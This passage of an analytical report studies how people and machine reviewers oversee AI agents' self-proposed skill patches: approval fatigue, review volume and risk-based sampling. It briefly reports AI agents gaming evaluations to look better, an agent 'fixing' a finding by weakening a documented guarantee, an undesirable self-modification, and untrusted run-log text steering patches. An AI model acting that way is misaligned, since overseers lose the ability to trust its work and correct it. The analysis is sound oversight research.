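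The programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who missed it. Warp's reported 60 seconds per skill edit looks short by comparison, though the difference doesn't prove that slowing down helps, since finding an error may itself take time.

In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. Some looked for a specific case where the assertion would fail, but mostly after they already suspected an error. The programmers used intuition 12 times and were wrong seven of those times. This suggests an easy habit for skill reviewers, which is to think of one case where the new instruction would give the wrong result before deciding whether it looks right. For the rule on reading dates as day first, a reviewer would quickly think of an American invoice.

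Reviewers probably miss more errors when patches are longer or more complicated. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. The developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI had written the revision made no detectable difference.

### Stated caution and observed behaviour

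Practitioners say they are stricter with AI-written changes. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, which relied on self-reports, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 practitioners who reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no change in thoroughness. The researchers had planted faults to make the files realistic but did not measure how many the participants found,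 so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

The label in that experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used that prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. For a skill patch, the equivalent is the correction that led to it, quoted next to the proposed line.

A label saying that the author had used AI had no detectable effect on how 447 Microsoft engineers rated code or its author. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had each engineer review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Written comments were optional at first, but some participants left none even on code with bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. The missing comments don't show how often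 reviewers missed bugs, because a reviewer can notice a bug and say nothing.

The engineers rated the same code higher when its supposed author was a principal engineer instead of a junior one. This matters for Warp's advice to give more weight to feedback from senior engineers. A reviewer who trusts a senior engineer might also trust the proposer's interpretation of that engineer's comment, even though the engineer didn't write the interpretation.

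### Explanations from the agent

A proposer usually explains its patch, but the explanation may not help the reviewer. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, some of the assertions came with an AI-written comment in English. The comments made people slower without making them more accurate overall, even when the comments matched the assertions exactly.

Incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, seem to have done some harm. Participants were less accurate with them than with exact comments. Compared with participants who had no comment, those with incomplete comments were more confident (4.25 out of 5 versus 3.99) but less accurate (54.3% versus 62.7%), though this difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

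The most common kind of explanation for a skill patch is probably an incomplete one. The summary "Clarifies that dates are day first" accurately describes the date patch but omits that the rule applies to every supplier. A reviewer who reads the summary first may then assume the patch covers only French invoices.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), an experiment with 34 participants, fuller explanations increased software engineers' trust in an AI code review tool. The experiment did not test whether explanations helped people reject wrong advice, so the increase in trust is not evidence of better judgment. A team also can't tell whether its explanations improve judgment by counting how many patches people accept.

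Explanations can also be wrong about what changed. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between the description and the code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, including descriptions of changes the agent never made. The affected pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge. A reviewer can catch these errors by comparing the description with the patch, but a false explanation of why the original run failed is harder to catch because nothing in the patch contradicts it.

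### Reviewing an agent's work from its log

If explanations are unreliable, the reviewer could read the run record instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices at the same time.

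| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a pizza to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the savings from annual passes to an aquarium | 10 of 12 |

These are joint failures of the agent and the person, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. The log recorded the agent's claim about what it had done, which is weaker evidence than the cart itself. A reviewer of a skill patch has the same reason to prefer the text that extract.py returned over the agent's statement that it extracted the date correctly.

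The researchers then tried three shorter summaries with another 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A fluent root-cause analysis could easily lead reviewers to accept a bad change for the same reason.

Participants found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements, so the final design listed those requirements and the agent's assumptions. A third group of 12 found errors faster with this design, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people who used the old display. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence still suggests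 that a clearer display can make reviewers feel better informed than they are.

### How often users say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before most commands. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of these requests.

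That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe and useful. A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary request on their screens with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

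Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people might be more careful with their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, the testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so people could do much better and still miss most of them.

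In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar approval requests, and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

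Skill patches have some advantages over commands for human review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and comparisons of old and new text among the most informative things an agent can show a user, and one-line commands among the least. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented and 3% of its individual requests. People often reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught, but they clearly don't approve plans automatically. A skill patch that arrives once a week will probably get similar attention. Someone who has turned on write approval in Hermes and faces 15 patches in one run is closer to the position of Anthropic's testers.

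### Sign-off as a formality

Critics of sign-off can use these results to argue that it mostly shifts blame from the company to the reviewer. The company can point to a person who approved the change, even though that person had little chance of finding the fault. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that summarising an agent's steps for its overseer creates "an illusion of accountability".

The criticism is right about sign-off that consists of reading a patch and its explanation. It applies less to faults that only someone with local knowledge would recognise, such as the false claim about suppliers, which a model and a test set may both miss. The main reply is that reviewers do badly because they have too little evidence, and that the system should give them more before they decide.

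Hermiq's *Skill learnings and self-improvement* describes the most complete version of this among the systems covered here. Hermiq is a platform on which organisations run agents and share skills. After each run, a model notes short observations about the skills the agent loaded. An observation that recurs in three runs is added to the skill's list of lessons. A model drafts a new version of the skill once the list has 20 entries, a regression test fails, or the skill's owner asks for one.

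The draft goes through two automatic checks before anyone sees it. A scanner discards the draft if it finds dangerous content. Hermiq then runs the old and new versions on the same test cases with the same agent, so that only the skill differs. If the new version scores worse, Hermiq discards it.

Hermiq treats a request for approval as invalid unless it includes the scan result, the difference in test scores, a summary of the lessons behind the change, and a link to the side-by-side comparison of the two versions. If a skill has no test cases, its draft can still reach a reviewer, but with the label "no eval evidence". The reviewer can accept, reject, or edit the draft. An edit triggers the checks again, which can catch any regression the reviewer's own wording introduces.

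Labeling untested patches is a good idea because people rarely notice missing evidence. Without the label, an untested patch looks much like one that passed its tests. But if most skills have no test cases, reviewers will see the label on nearly every request and may learn to ignore it.

Hermiq also sends the reviewer drafts that only tie with the current version, which SkillOpt would reject. In the earlier example, where the current skill passed 12 of 24 tasks, accepting ties would raise the harmful patch's chance of passing the gate from 11% to 21%. The reviewer would then see that the patch scored at least as well as the current skill, which could make it seem safer than it is.

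### Whether evidence improves the decision

Hermiq's page is a vendor's documentation and includes no data on whether reviewers make better decisions with these requests. The best support comes from an experiment on code. In *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), 28 programmers had to find the correct repair for a bug among several generated patches, all of which passed the available tests. They did this in three ways, each with a different bug and a limit of 20 minutes:

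| Method | Chose the correct patch | Average time | Felt confident in their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the patches | 20 of 28 | 11.75 minutes | 7 of 28 |
| Answering a tool's questions to filter the patches | 26 of 28 | 11.13 minutes | 10 of 28 |
| Comparing the values each patch produced when run | 28 of 28 | 7.51 minutes | 21 of 28 |

The comparison tool, iFix, showed the values from the faulty code and from each patch side by side and highlighted the differences. Confidence and accuracy rose together in this experiment, unlike in the experiments on comments and on the web agent's log.

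Some of the gain must also come from iFix grouping similar patches, which left people with fewer to read. The participants also knew that one of the patches was right. Reviewing a skill patch is harder, because there is only one proposal and it may be wrong.

Still, the studies fit together reasonably well. Kaufman and Murali's comments and Magentic-UI's summaries gave people a description of what the code or the agent did, and accuracy hardly improved. iFix gave people the results of running each patch. Since the tasks and participants were so different, this pattern is only a hint, but it suggests that a reviewer should see how the old and new skills handled particular cases. For the date patch, that could look like this:

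| Invoice | Correct date | Old skill | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 03/04/2026 | 3 April | 4 March | 3 April |
| American, 04/05/2026 | 5 April | 5 April | 4 May |

Anyone can see from this that the patch fixes one kind of invoice and breaks another, which a difference in total scores would hide.

More evidence also takes longer to read. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised company trial in which showing reviewers AI-written patches for their own comments increased the time they spent looking at a change by 5.5%, because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The increase disappeared when the company collapsed the patches by default. Collapsing is fine for optional material, but reviewers in a hurry would probably never open the table of invoices if it were collapsed, so it makes sense to show the cases that changed and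 collapse the rest.

A company could test all this on its own reviewers by mixing sound patches with deliberately faulty ones. Half the reviewers would see only the patch and its explanation, and the other half would also see the results of individual cases. The company should count both the faulty patches each group caught and the sound ones it rejected, since a group that rejected everything would catch every fault. To reliably distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 49%, it would need just over 80 judgments of faulty patches in each group, or more if each person judged several. That is feasible for a company the size of Salesforce, but not for a single team.

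### When the evidence itself is unreliable

Test results can mislead a reviewer too. The researchers behind a recent self-modifying system warn that such agents could exploit weaknesses in an evaluation and appear better without doing the real task any better, according to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*. A reviewer who relies on a score therefore needs some way to inspect the runs that produced it.

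Gen Agent Trust Hub's *self-heal* (2026), an audit of a skill that diagnoses and repairs other skills, notes that untrusted text in run records can also influence a proposed patch. One safeguard it lists is the user's approval of a before-and-after comparison, which protects very little if the user approves out of habit. Reviewers should ask where an instruction came from if no colleague requested it and no test case required it. Hermiq's reviewers can find out because it stores the runs and lessons behind each draft.

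A reviewer who misses a fault at sign-off may still find it later in the record of changes. In 2025, the researchers who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code, found an undesirable self-modification by inspecting its history. Reviewers can only do this if the history is kept. Hermiq records every change to a draft's status in an audit trail, along with which version of a skill each run used, whereas Hermes may delete old entries from its ledger.

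## Review when the number of proposals grows

Comparing results and opening run records take time, and agents can draft patches much faster than people can check them. In *MerchantBench*, two models patched a single skill 20 times in one run. The best evidence of how such a rapid rise in output affects review comes from ordinary code.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

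| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Reviewers mostly handled the extra work by approving without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

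Pull requests labelled as AI-written also spent about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Across the company, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge peaked near 66 hours, then fell because fewer changes went through careful review. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the 90th-percentile time was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise.

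These were code changes, not skill patches, and the company had set a public target and did not limit its spending on AI tools. A skill patch is usually shorter than a pull request, so reviewers may be able to review more of them. But an automatic proposer could far more than double the number of proposals.

### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. Authors also weren't disproportionately likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change. These results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

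The study is weaker evidence that review remained as effective as before. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and it is a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient. Reverts per developer rose, though more slowly than the number of pull requests. Developers also produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes, and without the company's issue tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new.

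The revert rate can stay the same while the share of faulty changes rises, because a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault and traces it to that change. Suppose 4% of 1,000 changes are faulty and engineers trace half of the faults. They revert 20 changes, or 2%. If 8% of the next 3,100 changes are faulty, but the busier engineers trace only a quarter of the faults, they revert 62 changes, which is still 2%.

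A company would learn even less about its skills from reverts, since a bad instruction often causes no visible failure. When someone does notice a bad instruction, they usually write another patch instead of reverting it, and the company would count that patch as additional output.

### Ten times as many patches

An example with assumed figures shows how volume and attention interact. A reviewer receives 40 skill patches a week, 10% of them harmful, and catches 70% of the harmful ones. When the number rises to 400 a week, the reviewer catches only 30% of the harmful ones. The reviewer's firm then adds a test gate that independently stops 60% of the harmful patches before the reviewer sees them.

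```
Harmful patches accepted each week

40 patches:              40 × 0.10 × 0.30        =  1.2
400 patches:            400 × 0.10 × 0.70        = 28
400 patches and a gate: 400 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 11.2
```

If the reviewer had remained as careful as before, 12 of the 400 would have got through. The other 16 got through because the reviewer paid less attention. Reviewing 40 patches a week at ten minutes each takes just under seven hours. With 400 patches, the same time allows one minute each, which is about what Warp's reviewers reportedly take.

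The gate's result depends heavily on the word "independently". The gate stops 24 of the 40 harmful patches, and the reviewer would catch 12 of the 40 without it, but these may be partly the same patches:

| Which harmful patches the reviewer can catch | Accepted each week |
|---|---|
| Only ones that the gate misses | 4 |
| An independent selection | 11.2 |
| Only ones that the gate already stops | 16 |

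In the last case, the reviewer adds nothing. This could easily happen with the date patch if the test set has no American invoices and the reviewer doesn't think of them either. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that two AI models that share blind spots miss almost as much together as one of them does alone.

A company can measure how much its checks overlap by planting faulty patches and recording which ones each check catches. It could then ask the reviewer to concentrate on what the gate cannot test, such as whether the firm has only European suppliers.

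### Fewer proposals

Combining patches reduces the number of decisions but makes each one harder. If the firm bundles its 400 patches into 40 groups of ten, the chance that a group contains no harmful patch is 0.9^10, or 35%. About 26 of the 40 groups would contain at least one, and rejecting a group for a single harmful patch would also discard nine good ones.

Larger changes are also harder to review. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that AI reviewers were less likely to detect a known bug in larger code changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. GitHub's *The executive's guide* lists small changes among the practices teams should keep when AI writes the code. Merging duplicate proposals makes sense, but bundling unrelated ones would make them harder to review.

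Requiring more evidence before anyone sees a patch is a better way to reduce the number of proposals. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, argues that a pull request without evidence that it works only moves the work downstream. For a skill patch, the required evidence could be a failed run, the same task succeeding with the patch, and several earlier tasks that still succeed.

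A threshold based on repetition, such as Hermiq's three runs, delays review. If a fault affects one task in 100 and the firm uses the skill 20 times a week, three examples take 15 weeks on average to appear. That is fine for a badly formatted report, but a person should review a payment to the wrong account after the first case.

### The riskiest patches or a random sample

Reviewers could instead review only a few patches and let the rest through after automatic checks. Meta's RADAR does this for code changes, using a risk score from a model trained to predict which changes will cause production incidents. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

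Which changes can skip human review depends on who or what wrote them. The safest half of changes from AI runbooks with a good record can qualify, but only the safest 20% from less established AI sources can. A separate AI reviewer must then classify every part of the change as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Approved changes from bots wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them. Engineers can ship some of their own low-risk changes immediately and have a colleague review them afterwards.

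Suppose a score for skill patches worked as well as Meta's example, and the reviewer read 40 patches a week carefully enough to catch 70% of the harmful ones. The table compares this with reading everything quickly and with reading 40 patches at random. The last column assumes an independent gate that rejects only harmful patches.

| What the reviewer reads | Harmful patches accepted, no gate | With the gate |
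|---|---|---|
| All of them, catching 30% | 28 | 11.2 |
| The 40 riskiest, catching 70% | 23.2 | 9.3 |
| A random 40, catching 70% | 37.2 | 14.8 |

Reading the riskiest patches helps, but less than one might expect. Without the gate, the reviewer would do better to skim every patch if the 40 riskiest contained fewer than 43% of the harmful ones.

A good risk score would be harder to build for skills than for code. Meta had records of production incidents to learn from, but few teams have such records for their skills. The size of a patch is also a poor guide to its risk, since changing a payment term from 30 days to 300 adds only one character. Until a team has incident records, it could rank patches by how much harm the skill could do, as Hermes users could when deciding what to approve in advance.

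Random sampling is a poor way to stop harmful patches, as the table shows, but it is the best way to estimate how many there are. If reviewers read only the patches that a score calls risky, they never find out what the score misses. The sample has to be large, though. If 1% of the patches were harmful and the reviewer caught 70% of those, the reviewer would find none in a weekly sample of 40 about three quarters of the time. The firm would have to combine several months of samples to conclude much.

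### What machine reviewers find

A machine can read all 400 patches with the same effort. Yang, He and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University tested how well models find known bugs in 1,000 past code changes from open-source projects. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its five most important comments 71.9% of the time, and each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, named the bug 47.7% of the time.

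Human and AI reviewers together would have found 82.1% of the bugs, but that figure depends largely on how the researchers built the test. Half of the bugs were ones that people had caught before the merge, so the human score was fixed at 50%. The more useful results are that the AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that people had let through and missed about 20% of those they had caught, so each kind of reviewer catches bugs that the other misses.

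Results were up to 25.5% worse in two large company repositories, where bugs more often depended on knowledge that wasn't visible in the change. Reviews of skill changes could have the same problem, because a skill's most valuable lines may record facts about one firm. The test measured the bugs found but not false alarms.

False alarms could use up the time that machine review saves. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models can find fault with correct code, and that elaborate prompts can make this worse. If a machine reviewer flagged 60% of the 40 harmful patches and 20% of the 360 sound ones each week, 72 of its 96 flags would be false.

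Letting a machine reviewer edit proposals adds another risk, because it can break correct ones. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and rewrote GPT-5.5's drafts, the share of correct solutions rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it broke 13 correct solutions and repaired only three wrong ones. A machine reviewer's edits should therefore go back through the test gate.

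### When reviewers share their errors

Adding a different model is an obvious way to protect against shared blind spots, and in one study it helped reviewers find more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The study is also small, has a single author, and had to exclude some records of uncertain origin.

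Yang, He and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing models. Combining three reviews from one model did slightly better than combining three from different models. In one case, all the frontier models they compared accepted a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the code was meant to do. A proposer's explanation could mislead several machine reviewers in the same way, so it would be sensible to have at least one of them judge the patch and the test results before seeing the explanation.

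A similar pattern appears outside software. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a scientific paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. This overlap means a second AI review adds less new criticism than its length suggests. It doesn't measure shared mistakes, because some of the shared criticisms will be correct.

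Combining different kinds of checks seems more promising. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) tested four AI judges on 100 generated programs in COBOL, an old business language. The judges found about 45 to 63% of the errors on their own, and up to 74% with hints from a conventional program that analysed the code. For skills, an ordinary script could confirm that every file and command mentioned in a patch exists, leaving the model to judge the instructions.

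### A machine reviewer for skills

*Skill Improver*, from the security company Trail of Bits, applies machine review directly to skills. One agent reviews a skill, another fixes the problems, and the first agent reviews the result. By default, the cycle stops after five rounds or when a review finds no critical or major problems, whichever comes first.

A ledger records every finding and its verdict, and carries over to later runs. Reviewers cannot reopen a rejected finding without new evidence. This rule prevents the agents from arguing about one point indefinitely, and the ledger gives a person a compact account of what the agents considered.

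The loop also stops when the fixes are not converging, which may mean that the same findings recur, that their number doesn't fall, or that a fix has only moved a problem elsewhere. A person then has to make a design decision, which the next run receives word for word. mabl limits the number of rounds on a theme, whereas this rule responds to signs that more rounds won't help. If the loop runs out of rounds, it must report that it reached its cap without converging and list the remaining problems.

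After every round of fixes, ordinary software checks which files have changed and stops the loop if any are outside the permitted scope. This enforces the limit more firmly than a written instruction in a skill, like the one in Warp's starter version. The loop never commits its changes, so a person still decides whether to keep them.

Trail of Bits also describes a failure that explains some of these rules. An agent that imitated the loop without its safeguards "fixed" a finding by weakening the guarantee in the documentation. The same could happen with the invoice skill if a review found that it promises to match every invoice to a purchase order but has no step for doing so. An agent could resolve the contradiction by deleting the promise, which would leave the firm worse off.

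The safeguards don't fully remove this danger, because the reviewing agent still has to notice that a fix has lowered the standard. The reviewer mostly examines how the skill is written, including its description, structure and references. A skill can therefore pass review without improving an agent's work, and Trail of Bits gives no figures on whether agents do better work with the skill.

### Trial use with rollback

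A firm can also test a patch on real work. It sends some tasks to the patched skill and the rest to the old one, compares the results, and rolls the patch back if the patched skill does worse. This can expose faults in kinds of work that the test set leaves out.

Comparing the agent's success rate with and without a patch works well for detecting large effects. If a patch lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%, about 30 tasks with each version will usually reveal it. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 700 tasks with each version, at the usual standards of an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For 400 patches a week, that would mean 560,000 tasks a week, before allowing for patches that affect one another. Few firms have that much work for their agents, and somebody must also know whether each task succeeded.

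Customers or suppliers may suffer the failures in the meantime. The firm can avoid this by running the new version alongside the old one without letting the new one act. It would then see that the patched skill would have paid an American supplier late. This requires running each trial task twice.

### Whether sign-off should be permanent

Salesforce wants human review of skills to become optional once its automatic reviewer is trusted, and it already lets some file types merge without a person. Adams and colleagues make a more developed case for reducing human review of code. They argue that people cannot keep up if they have to read most changes, and that reading routine changes takes attention away from dangerous ones. Written comments fell at the company He and colleagues studied, which suggests that a company that insists on reading every change may end up reading none of them properly.

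Meta's best evidence is RADAR's low incident rate, but this evidence is weaker because RADAR selects safer changes. According to a footnote, experts examined all the incidents and, if its awkward wording means what it seems to, judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That would address the selection problem for those incidents, but experts who already know about an incident may misjudge what a colleague would have noticed beforehand.

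By contrast, mabl requires a person to approve every merge. Osmani and GitHub come close to this but don't state it as a rule for every change. Osmani would use tests and manual checks to show that code works, and keep review for risk, intent and accountability. GitHub's guide calls tests necessary but not sufficient, and relies on experienced people to check that changes are logically correct and fit the organisation's priorities. For example, tests can show that the invoice skill applies a 60-day payment term correctly, but not whether the firm wants to pay its suppliers that late.

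People also learn from review what their agents have been instructed to do. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that when code changes are approved automatically, team members learn less from one another's changes. They think the tradeoff is currently favourable but may shift as automation spreads. The loss could be greater for skills, because someone who hasn't read the instructions for a year will find it hard to notice drift.

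Supporters and opponents of requiring human approval for every change disagree on two questions. The first is whether a good record on past changes predicts that the next one will be good, particularly after a policy or a supplier changes. The second is how many harmful patches people catch that automatic checks miss when reviewing at their normal speed. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy quoted in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check agents' work in time. If that has already happened, requiring a signature on every change preserves little human oversight.

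Human review may also add less as models improve. In the same article, Daniel O'Connell of the AI-testing firm EquiStamp compares programming with chess, where people working with computers were briefly the strongest players, until computers played better without them. He does not conclude that people should give up sign-off, and he worries about losing control of such systems. The comparison is also limited because chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, while a firm can change how it wants an invoice handled.

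Yang, He and colleagues accept fully automatic review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. That seems right for skills too, if the patch is easy to reverse and doesn't alter permissions or the tests. A firm could decide when to extend the exemption from human review by having people check a random sample of automatically accepted patches, without telling them the machine's verdict. If they found no harmful patch in 300, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of automatically accepted patches contained a harmful fault its reviewers could recognise. It would have to repeat the sampling whenever it changed the model, the tests or the conventions.
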